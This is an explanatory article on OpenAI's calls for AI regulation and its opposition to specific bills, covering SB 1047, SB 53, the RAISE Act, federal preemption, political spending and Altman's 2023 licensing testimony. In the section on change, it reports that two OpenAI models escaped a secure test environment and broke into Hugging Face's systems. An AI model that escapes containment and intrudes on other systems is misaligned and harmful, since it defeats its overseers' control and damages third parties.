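# OpenAI's Calls for AI Regulation and Its Opposition to Specific Bills

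## The company, the people and the places where AI rules are made

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, which brought generative AI to a mass public after its release in November 2022. Since 2023 the company has asked governments to regulate AI while opposing particular bills that would do so. In May 2023 its chief executive asked the US Senate to license the most powerful AI systems. In August 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill covering such systems, and in 2025 it asked the federal government to override state AI laws. In 2026 it endorsed several state safety laws and asked Congress for mandatory rules. Critics and defenders interpret this record very differently, and much of their disagreement depends on points of American lawmaking and campaign finance that are easy to confuse.

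Most of these bills concern frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest capability available. Laws usually define them by how much computing power or money a developer uses to train them, so the duties apply to a few large companies.

### OpenAI and the people involved

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It added a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise capital, and in October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public mission alongside shareholders' returns. The original nonprofit still appoints the board. In May 2025, Altman defended the plan to senators as a way to raise the money the company needed and "still stick to our mission", according to Goldman (2025) in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow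 down’ U.S.* Goldman also reported that by then nearly a fifth of the company worked in sales, and half of the staff who had once studied the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. A memo from Brockman has since made "time-discounted revenue" the company's guiding measure ahead of a stock market listing planned for 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*.

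Altman is OpenAI's chief executive and its main public voice. Brockman, its president, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes candidates who favour state AI safety laws. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that he later told staff he had no plans to give another $25 million. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, signed the company's letter against SB 1047. Chris Lehane, a political strategist who worked in the Clinton White House and later at Airbnb, heads global affairs, the department that deals with governments.

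Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 and its lighter successor, SB 53. Voters elected him in November 2026 to succeed Nancy Pelosi in Congress, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's frontier-model safety law, and lost a primary for Congress in June 2026. Nathan Calvin is a lawyer at Encode, a small nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety laws. OpenAI sent Encode a legal demand for documents in 2025.

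### Where a rule can come from

Congress can pass a statute that binds the whole country. This takes a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to overcome a veto. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). A House draft from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Senate negotiators have worked on a text that would legally require AI companies to take reasonable precautions against harm (a duty of care), let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

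Federal agencies can write regulations only under powers that Congress has given them. Without such a grant, the Supreme Court has held, an agency "literally has no power to act" (quoted in Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption*, 2017). No federal agency has a general power to license AI models, so the licensing that Altman proposed in 2023 would have required an act of Congress. In the meantime, the government relies on older statutes and voluntary agreements. In June 2026 it used export controls to stop people who are not US citizens from using two models made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. OpenAI and several competitors have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, examine their models before release, and an executive order of June 2026 kept such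 access voluntary.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It must rest on a statute or the president's constitutional powers, which limits its effect on state law. President Trump signed the most important one on AI regulation, Executive Order 14365, on 11 December 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026). It directed agencies to challenge state AI laws and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones, but it did not cancel any state law. Crowell & Moring's *Executive order tries to thwart onerous AI state regulation* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the order lacks the force of law and depends on agencies to carry it out. It adds that state laws will probably stay in effect even if the government sues. The Justice Department set up a task force on 9 January 2026 to bring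 such suits. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) found that the department was the only agency to meet the order's 11 March deadline. On 20 March, the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress to override state AI laws, which the order could not do.

At the state level, the legislature passes a bill and the governor signs or vetoes it. A state law binds companies that do business in the state. Developers are unlikely to train a separate model for California, so a single large state can influence practice across the country. CSIS counts hundreds of state AI bills in the past few years, on a wide range of topics. It finds that the strictest proposals for frontier models failed, while milder ones, closer to what companies already did, became law. The industry calls the resulting mixture of state rules a patchwork.

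Bills also change a good deal before they reach a governor. The first version of the RAISE Act required outside evaluations of a developer's models, but legislators removed the requirement before the governor signed the bill. California's SB 53 gained a similar requirement in July 2025 and then lost it. A company's support or opposition therefore means little without a date, because the company may have been judging a different version from the one that became law.

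### Preemption

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can preempt state law explicitly in a statute. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) explains that courts can also infer preemption when federal rules fill a whole field such as nuclear safety, when nobody could obey both sets of rules at once, or when a state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

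How much power a preemptive law takes from the states depends on its design. The federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, for example, is a floor. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, a worker covered by both a federal and a state minimum is entitled to the higher of the two, so an employer in a state with a $15 minimum cannot legally pay that worker $7.25.

Federal meat inspection law works as a ceiling. It forbids states to impose requirements on slaughterhouses "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. California had added stricter rules, and in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012) the Supreme Court held that federal law displaced them, even though a slaughterhouse could have complied with both. Congress decides through the wording of a statute whether states may go further than federal law. For example, the federal law on electronic money transfers leaves in place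 any state law that gives consumers greater protection.

Congress can also preempt state laws without replacing them. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate rejected in July by a nearly unanimous vote, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026). A request for "one national standard" can thus mean a strict federal law that states may exceed, a weak one that they may not exceed, or almost no law at all.

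The general arguments for and against federal preemption are older than AI. Adkins and colleagues write that those who favour broad preemption point to the benefits of uniform rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents value states' freedom to experiment and think state and local governments answer more directly to the people they govern.

### Four ways to spend money on politics

Lobbying is the most direct way for a company to influence AI rules. The company pays staff or outside firms to press its case with officials, and federal law requires it to report its spending every quarter. OpenAI spent $1 million on federal lobbying in the first three months of 2026, then its highest quarterly total, while Anthropic spent $1.6 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's spending rose to $1.2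 million the next quarter. These federal figures exclude anything OpenAI spent on lobbying in state capitals such as Sacramento or Albany.

An executive's personal donation comes from the individual's own money, and election law treats it as the individual's own act. The law caps what a person may give to a candidate or to an ordinary political action committee (PAC), which collects money and passes some of it to candidates. The limit for a PAC is $5,000 a year, but gifts to a super PAC have no cap. Brockman's $25 million is more than eleven times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. Campaign finance law does not settle whether a gift of that size also carries out the employer's policy, so answering that requires other evidence.

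A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024) traces super PACs to two 2010 court rulings. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court allowed companies and unions to spend their own funds on elections, reasoning that independent spending does not create a risk of corruption. An appeals court then concluded that the government had no grounds to limit contributions to groups that only spend independently. If a super PAC makes an advertisement at a candidate's request, the law treats the cost as a contribution to that candidate, which super PACs may not make.

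Both companies and individuals may give to super PACs, with exceptions. The Federal Election Commission's guidance *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists federal contractors among the donors super PACs may not accept money from. The ban applies to the contractor, but its executives may still give their own money.

Super PACs must name their donors in public filings, but certain nonprofits need not. USAFacts' *Dark money definition* describes how a donor can give to a "social welfare" organisation or a trade association, whose main activity cannot be politics. The group then buys political advertisements and reports the purchase, so the public can look up the advertisement and its price but not who supplied the money. The nonprofit can also pass funds to a super PAC, whose filing will then show the nonprofit's name but not its donors.

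Leading the Future is a super PAC and must disclose its donors, so Brockman's gift is on the public record. Build American AI, an affiliated advocacy nonprofit, does not have to disclose its donors.

### Third-party subpoenas

Before an American civil trial, each side can demand evidence from the other. A third-party subpoena demands evidence from someone who is not a party to the lawsuit. In federal courts, Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs these subpoenas, which can require the recipient to hand over documents and emails or to answer questions under oath. A lawyer for one of the parties can issue one without first asking a judge, and a recipient who ignores it risks being held in contempt of court.

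A subpoena must seek material relevant to a claim or defence in the case, and the demand must be proportionate to what the case needs, according to Reed Smith's *Nonparty subpoenas require reasonableness*. Rule 45, as published by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, also protects recipients from undue burden and expense. A recipient can object, or ask a judge to narrow or cancel the demand. Either step usually means paying a lawyer, and a small organisation bears that cost before any judge has considered whether the request was reasonable. OpenAI sent its subpoenas to Encode and other advocacy groups during a lawsuit that Musk had brought against the company.

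### Timeline, May 2023 to December 2026

- May 2023: Altman asks the Senate for a federal agency to license powerful AI models.
- August 2024: OpenAI sends Wiener a letter opposing SB 1047.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- March 2025: OpenAI asks the White House for federal preemption of state AI laws.
- 8 May 2025: Altman returns to the Senate and warns against rules that slow the industry down.
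- June 2025: The New York legislature passes the RAISE Act.
- July 2025: The Senate rejects the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- July 2025: The White House publishes America's AI Action Plan.
- August 2025: Leading the Future launches with money from Brockman, his wife Anna and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.
- August 2025: Encode receives OpenAI's subpoena.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
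- October 2025: Calvin describes the subpoena in public.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs the executive order on state AI laws.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act.
- 9 January 2026: The Justice Department sets up its AI Litigation Task Force.
- During 2026: OpenAI endorses several state safety laws and asks Congress for mandatory rules.
- 20 March 2026: The White House publishes its legislative framework.
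- By mid-2026: Illinois approves SB 315, a safety bill that adds independent audits.
- 4 June 2026: Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill becomes public.
- June 2026: Bores loses the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district.
- September 2026: News emerges of the Senate draft that would override state AI laws.
- 1 October 2026: News emerges that Brockman plans no second $25 million gift.
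- November 2026: Wiener wins election to Congress.
- December 2026: News emerges of Brockman's memo on revenue.

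## Four explanations of OpenAI's record

OpenAI's officials, its critics and the reporters who cover it explain this record in four main ways. The company says it has always wanted federal rules and objected only when states tried to write them. Many safety advocates say OpenAI offers only lip service, praising regulation in general while resisting whichever bill might pass. Others see regulatory capture, in which a market leader uses both its calls for rules and its opposition to them to shape the rules it will have to follow. Still others think the company changed its position as its models grew more capable, security incidents occurred and its own staff objected. Some people hold more than one of these views, and Encode's Nathan Calvin has supplied evidence for two of them.

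### Consistency

In its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it wanted "a federally-driven set of AI policies, rather than a patchwork of state laws". It argued that the gravest risks, such as AI helping people build biological weapons, are matters of national security, and that the expertise to handle them is in federal agencies. Altman's 2023 proposal also called for a federal body. On this account, OpenAI's disagreement with Wiener has been much more about which level of government should regulate AI than about whether to regulate it.

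Lehane describes OpenAI's support for state laws in 2026, which looks like a reversal, as another way to get much the same standards the company had first sought from Congress. He told Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* that California and New York were going to regulate no matter what OpenAI did, and that the only open question was how. The company therefore encouraged large states to copy one another, an approach Lehane calls reverse federalism. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (September 2026), he asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements before it adjourned and described state bills as no substitute for them.

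Defenders of this account also have to explain the political money, which they do by distinguishing the company's actions from its president's. OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to super PACs or candidates, that Brockman had acted in a personal capacity and that no outside group spoke for it. It asked the public to judge its policy views "by what we say and do publicly".

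### Lip service

Wiener answered OpenAI's letter the day it was sent. In a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), he said that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill" and that OpenAI had already committed several times to the safety evaluations the bill would require. According to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, he agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would. If he was right about Congress, OpenAI could ask for federal rules with little risk of facing them, while the defeat of SB 1047 left frontier developers without binding rules.

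Calvin told Politico that OpenAI had worked to weaken SB 1047, then SB 53, and then New York's RAISE Act, in the last case largely by pressing Governor Hochul to bring the bill close to California's law. Because these bills differed greatly in strictness, advocates infer that OpenAI objected to binding duties of any kind, and that its preference for federal regulation was a convenient justification.

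Some critics extend the charge to the super PAC Leading the Future. The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, rejects OpenAI's attempts to distance itself from the super PAC. Its director, Sacha Haworth, called OpenAI and the super PAC "two sides of the same coin." Haworth said the super PAC was trying to keep candidates who would pass the strongest safety laws out of Congress, and that OpenAI also opposed those laws.

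The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by tech workers and labour unions, launched in June 2026 to counter groups such as Leading the Future, according to Blavity. Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer at OpenAI, gave it $200,000. Cerón Uribe said the group was pushing back against Brockman and other technology billionaires who wanted to keep AI unregulated. Leading the Future says it supports federal rules and opposes only policies that would stifle innovation. The Guardrails Alliance's complaint is about Brockman's network, so it counts against OpenAI only to the extent that his donations reflect company policy.

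### Regulatory capture

The classic theory of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established firms can benefit from strict regulation because it keeps newcomers out. *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business. In 40 years it never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline).

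Later scholars widened the term. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes Ernesto Dal Bó's definition: the "process through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". It also gives reasons to expect capture in AI: the technology changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and officials who lack expertise must get it from companies with a stake in the outcome. But Dal Bó's definition covers almost any successful lobbying, including lobbying that leaves the public better off.

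Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), define regulatory capture more narrowly, as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. A law that serves the public interest does not qualify, even if industry asked for it. Their definition covers weak regulation as well as the excessive regulation that worried Stigler.

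A self-interested proposal can therefore still be good policy. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. If the company already does thorough safety testing, the public gains from the rule even though the company wanted an advantage. So a critic who alleges capture must show both that OpenAI stood to benefit from a proposal and that the public would lose, and people disagree about what the public interest requires. Experts in 15 of the study's 17 interviews wanted regulation to prevent harm, but the interviews produced 14 different goals in all, including innovation, privacy and fairness.

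The interviews took place in January and February 2024 with people in government, universities and advocacy organisations. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of those three thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. The channel of influence the experts mentioned most often was agenda-setting, or steering the problems and solutions that officials consider, for example by offering a company's voluntary practices as the model for a law. Most did not believe US AI policy was already captured. According to the study, many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, which fits the charge of lip service equally well. The sample is small and includes nobody then working for a developer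 of general-purpose AI, and the interviews predate OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 by six months.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 patterns of corporate influence and found 249 cases. Arguments that regulation is unnecessary or stifles innovation were among the most common. The count reflects press coverage of the industry during the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and three international AI summits, and cannot show how far any one company changed a law.

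Accusations of capture were common in 2023, the year Altman proposed licensing. Wei and colleagues list several from people in the industry, including the investor Marc Andreessen; Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. All three had a stake in open models, which anyone can download and modify. Licensing works poorly for such models because a government that withdraws a permit cannot recall copies people already have. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of accusations that serve the accuser's interests. Andreessen later gave $25 million to Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

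The academic paper *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) raises a related concern, citing a white paper in which OpenAI urged European regulators to interpret the rules for high-risk systems narrowly, and testimony to Congress by executives from OpenAI and other companies. Asking for licences in Washington and narrow rules in Brussels is consistent with wanting to influence the terms of regulation in both places, even if the two requests seem inconsistent about how much regulation the company wants.

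Several journalists applied this argument to the events of 2026. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, wrote that OpenAI's positions stop contradicting each other once the reader asks "who holds the pen". Gizmodo wrote that AI companies were trying to "work the refs" in the states. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, favoured regulation but warned against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026), said that OpenAI can absorb the cost of stricter security rules more easily than some competitors.

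Lehane has answered that frontier rules should bind only the few well-funded laboratories that build the most capable systems, and that a federal law should not entrench incumbents. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), technology companies have rarely lobbied for new regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades, and large ones have more often exploited existing rules. This pattern weakens the version of the theory that depends on shutting out start-ups, but it has less bearing on the fear that a company will help write rules too weak to constrain it.

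### Change

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The following month OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the company wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing. In September OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, and Lehane wrote that it now supported some of them, which it had not endorsed before, "after reconsidering in light of the recent jump in capabilities". Euronews headlined its report *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026).

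OpenAI's staff had been pressing for a change since the spring. Transformer reported that employees confronted Lehane about the company's links to Leading the Future at a tense meeting in May, and were disappointed by OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Within weeks OpenAI stopped supporting that bill and endorsed the much stricter SB 315. The timing is consistent with staff having influenced the decision, but Transformer does not report anyone at OpenAI saying they did. By July seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, according to Fearn. Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, took the donations as a sign that employees felt free to oppose their leaders openly.

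Calvin's view of Illinois matters more because he is one of OpenAI's main critics. He told Politico that he had expected the company to push for a copy of the California and New York laws without audits, and was pleasantly surprised when it endorsed a bill that required audits. He called OpenAI's earlier conduct "extremely reactive and haphazard" and thought its endorsement in Illinois looked more like a "deliberate reset".

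A company may change its position because it has learned something or because the old position has become a political liability. Lehane gave the first kind of reason when he told VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, that OpenAI's urgency on frontier safety was a response to "rapidly advancing capabilities". VandeHei and Allen connected its plans to the midterm elections that week, after which they expected Washington to be harsher on AI companies. OpenAI's support for strict rules should survive a return to friendlier politics if it moved because of what its models could do, but may not if it moved because of the elections.

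### What each explanation predicts

Each explanation has different implications for five parts of the record.

| | Consistency | Lip service | Capture | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Content of the bills opposed** | OpenAI opposes strict and mild state bills alike, and accepts the same duties in a federal bill. | It opposes any binding bill that could pass, state or federal, and its objections shift from bill to bill. | It opposes duties that cost it more than its rivals, and supports those that match what it already does. | It opposes provisions in early bills that it later accepts. |
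| **Preemption without federal rules** | It refuses this, or asks for preemption only as part of a federal safety law. | It welcomes this, because state laws are the ones most likely to bind it. | It accepts this if it expects to shape whatever replaces the state laws. | It supports this at first and stops after an identifiable event. |
| **Subpoenas** | They seek evidence for the Musk lawsuit and leave the recipients' policy work alone. | They reach into policy work and burden groups that campaign for bills. | They go to the groups with most influence over the text of laws. | Staff object to them, and the company abandons the tactic. |
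| **Political money** | The company gives none, and executives' gifts follow their personal views. | Money goes against sponsors of strong safety laws, state or federal. | Money favours candidates who will let the industry help write the rules. | Leaders and staff fund opposing sides, and leaders' giving shifts with the company's position. |
| **Once state laws pass** | It complies and keeps asking Congress for rules at least as strong. | It praises the laws it has weakened and seeks a federal law to override them. | It promotes the laws that suit it as a template and resists costly additions. | It supports stricter laws than before, including some it once fought. |

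Some of these predictions overlap. A company paying lip service and a company seeking capture might both praise a weak state law after it passes, but only the company seeking capture would be likely to support a strict rule that OpenAI can afford and its competitors cannot. The consistency and lip-service explanations differ most clearly on preemption without federal rules. A company that sincerely wants federal regulation has little reason to remove state laws before Congress passes rules to replace them, unless it expects Congress to act soon.

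The capture and change explanations can fit almost any record unless their proponents are specific. Someone who alleges capture needs to identify who would bear the cost of a rule and what the public would lose. Someone who believes OpenAI changed needs to name a cause for each shift and show that it came first. The explanations can also be true of different periods or people. For example, OpenAI could have professed support for regulation without meaning it in 2024 and changed its position in 2026, while Brockman followed his own political views.

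## What Altman asked the Senate for in 2023

Altman testified on 16 May 2023 at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. ChatGPT was less than six months old, and OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry. Senator Dick Durbin expressed surprise that large companies had come to "plead with us to regulate them", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023).

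Altman gave the senators several versions of his licensing proposal over the following five weeks. He gave the strongest in his spoken answers and was more cautious in the written versions before and after.

### The written testimony and the three-part plan

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote that companies working on the most powerful models should test them internally and externally before release and publish the results. To ensure this, he suggested that the government "consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Registration only requires a developer to tell the government about a model, while licensing requires the developer to get permission, which can be taken away.

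Altman also suggested that a broad range of experts help write and update the safety standards, and that governments consider how licensing could work across borders. He did not propose a new federal agency in this document or ask Congress to override state laws.

Altman went further in person. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, pointed out that building a nuclear power plant requires a licence from a federal commission, and asked whether AI tools should need licences too. Altman replied that OpenAI had "been calling for this". He said the company would be enthusiastic about a new agency and agreed that the agency should be able to revoke licences.

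John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, then asked each witness to name two or three rules they would introduce if they were in charge. Altman named three:

- A new agency would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", make sure developers met safety standards, and revoke the licences of those that did not.
- The government would set safety standards based on dangerous capabilities, and a model would have to pass specific tests before release. One test might check whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's control.
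- Independent experts, separate from both the company and the agency, would audit whether a model met the standards.

This plan would have let the government stop a release, whereas a company required only to test its model and publish the results could still release it if the results were poor.

Kennedy asked for the details in writing, and Altman agreed to send them. In *Questions for the Record*, dated 22 June, Altman (2023) supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models. He compared these to licences in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. But he no longer mentioned a new agency or compulsory independent audits. He wrote that licence holders could be required to assess risks before release, and that they might do the assessments themselves.

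Kennedy had also asked for a specific list of tests that a model must pass before release. Altman described how OpenAI made release decisions at the time, but he did not propose pass marks that Congress could write into law. The company sometimes set numerical targets, such as the share of harmful requests a model should refuse, and in other cases it judged more broadly whether it understood the risks well enough. He enclosed the GPT-4 System Card, OpenAI's own report on the model's risks, which described the capabilities the company had investigated.

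### Who would have needed a licence

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, told Altman that any law would have to define what it covered. Altman said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power used to build a model, though regulators would have to adjust the threshold as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, although he thought this would be harder to write. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he suggested models that could manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and models that could help create new biological agents.

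The example of manipulation could have applied broadly. Earlier in the hearing, Altman had told Senator Josh Hawley that models' ability to persuade and manipulate people was one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year. But he told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was not meant for "what these models are capable of today". He wanted it as AI approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.

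Altman said licensing should apply only above the threshold, to spare small companies, independent researchers and open-source developers, though they might still need some rules. He told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other companies in the lead. He also warned against rules that a company like his could handle but a smaller one could not.

Altman meant the licences for future systems, so OpenAI would probably not have needed one for anything it was selling in May 2023. He also testified that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. His proposal would therefore have placed little immediate burden on OpenAI, which supports the critics who call it lip service. But an agency with the powers he described could later have delayed each of OpenAI's flagship models or stopped the company from selling them.

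Altman's three points left so much open that a legislator could have turned them into a strict regime or a very weak one. In his June answers, he acknowledged that nobody had settled how to define the covered models or how to avoid burdening smaller firms. He also did not say who would choose the auditors, how long the agency could take to decide, or what would happen to a model already in use if its developer lost its licence.

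### The post on superintelligence

Six days after the hearing, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) on the company's website. They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems much more capable than even AGI. They thought AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years.

They proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The body would cover projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. Its inspectors could examine systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers released a model. They also suggested that leading developers coordinate, perhaps by agreeing to limit how fast frontier capabilities grew each year. That limit went beyond what Altman had asked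 of the Senate, where he had opposed a six-month pause in training and argued for safety standards instead.

The three also said explicitly that companies and open-source projects below the threshold should be free to build models without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies, and expected the strict rules to apply to later, more powerful models, as Altman had told Hirono. The post is the clearest evidence of what Brockman supported in 2023, two years before he helped fund Leading the Future.

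### Lobbying on the EU AI Act

On 20 June 2023, two days before the date on Altman's written answers to the Senate, TIME published Billy Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. Perrigo had used freedom of information requests to obtain documents from the European Commission, including a white paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

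The EU was then negotiating its AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, face heavy duties on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. OpenAI sought several changes:

- It opposed treating general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves. It argued that GPT-3, the model it was then selling, was not high-risk, although customers could put it to high-risk uses.
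- It opposed a proposed amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if they generated text or images that people could mistake for human work. It thought a separate duty to label AI content would be enough.
- It asked for exemptions for some uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions for a person to review.
- It wanted providers to be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without first going through a lengthy new assessment.

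The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not class general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It gave the providers of foundation models, the large models on which other products are built, a shorter list of duties, including assessing risks and disclosing the use of copyrighted training material. Parliament also left out the amendment on content that people could mistake for human work. The Act that became law in 2024 kept separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful. It also exempts many systems that only prepare or assist human decisions, which is close to what OpenAI had requested for job descriptions and exam questions.

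OpenAI replied that it had sent the paper at the request of EU policymakers. It said that the Act had since changed substantially and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied against placing the burden on makers of general-purpose systems, so the match between OpenAI's requests and the law does not show that OpenAI caused the changes.

The lobbying is also more consistent with the Senate testimony than TIME's headline suggests. OpenAI wanted light rules for GPT-3 in Brussels, and eight months later in Washington, Altman did not want existing models to require licences. A company could take both positions because it believed only future systems were dangerous, or because it wanted to postpone strict rules for as long as possible, since a more powerful model would always be coming.

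Altman's remarks in London that May made the second reading more plausible. He said OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but could stop operating in Europe if it was unable to. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

### Objections to licensing

Montgomery disagreed with Altman at the hearing. IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as hiring or lending, and thought existing regulators could enforce them. When Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, she said, "I don't think so", though she accepted that some tools might need a licence. Later, when Senator Cory Booker questioned her, she agreed that Congress could work on a specialised agency while also using existing ones. Hirono doubted that use-based rules would be enough, because the same general-purpose tool can write a joke or help someone commit election fraud.

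Marcus supported both licensing and an agency. He wanted a process like drug approval, in which developers would have to show outside scientists that a model's benefits exceeded its harms before releasing it to a hundred million people. But he warned that regulatory capture could lead to rules that looked serious without really changing anything, or to requirements that only large companies could meet.

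Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He preferred to let people harmed by AI sue the companies. Marcus answered that lawsuits could take a decade and would leave gaps. Blumenthal supported stronger oversight but told the witnesses that a new agency without money and scientific expertise would be no match for their companies.

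Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, an AI policy research centre, thought Altman had asked for too little. In the AI Now Institute's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Urges AI Regulation in Senate Hearing*, she called for limits on AI in policing and on the use of biometric data, such as face scans. She found it ironic that people who were rapidly releasing these systems were also warning about their harms. A licence for frontier models would have done little about the problems she raised, which often involve much less powerful systems.

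Open-source developers and investors thought Altman had asked for too much. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face compared a licence to train models with a licence to write code and warned that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, developed the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023). He wrote that a model is a general-purpose tool and its developer cannot guarantee how others will adapt it. He argued that if developers had to prove their models safe before releasing them, only a few companies and governments would have full access to the most powerful ones.

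In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), Marc Andreessen used the phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists", which the economist Bruce Yandle coined in 1983 for the unlikely allies behind some regulations. The Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, while the bootleggers profited from the ban. Andreessen called AI executives bootleggers if they stood to gain from a government-protected cartel.

Altman's exemption for small and open developers answers part of this criticism. It would have protected a start-up that built modest models, but anyone who wanted to publish a frontier model openly would still have needed permission. If Congress had set a high threshold, licensing would have covered only a few companies already spending enormous sums on training, but a low threshold, or one that stayed fixed while computing became cheaper, would have covered many more developers. Altman had not proposed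 a number, so his critics could reasonably fear that the requirement would be broad.

### The May 2025 testimony

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee, chaired by Republican Ted Cruz of Texas. In his prepared statement, he asked for more AI infrastructure in the United States but not for new safety rules. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described the hearing as a "notable shift in posture" for industry leaders such as Altman.

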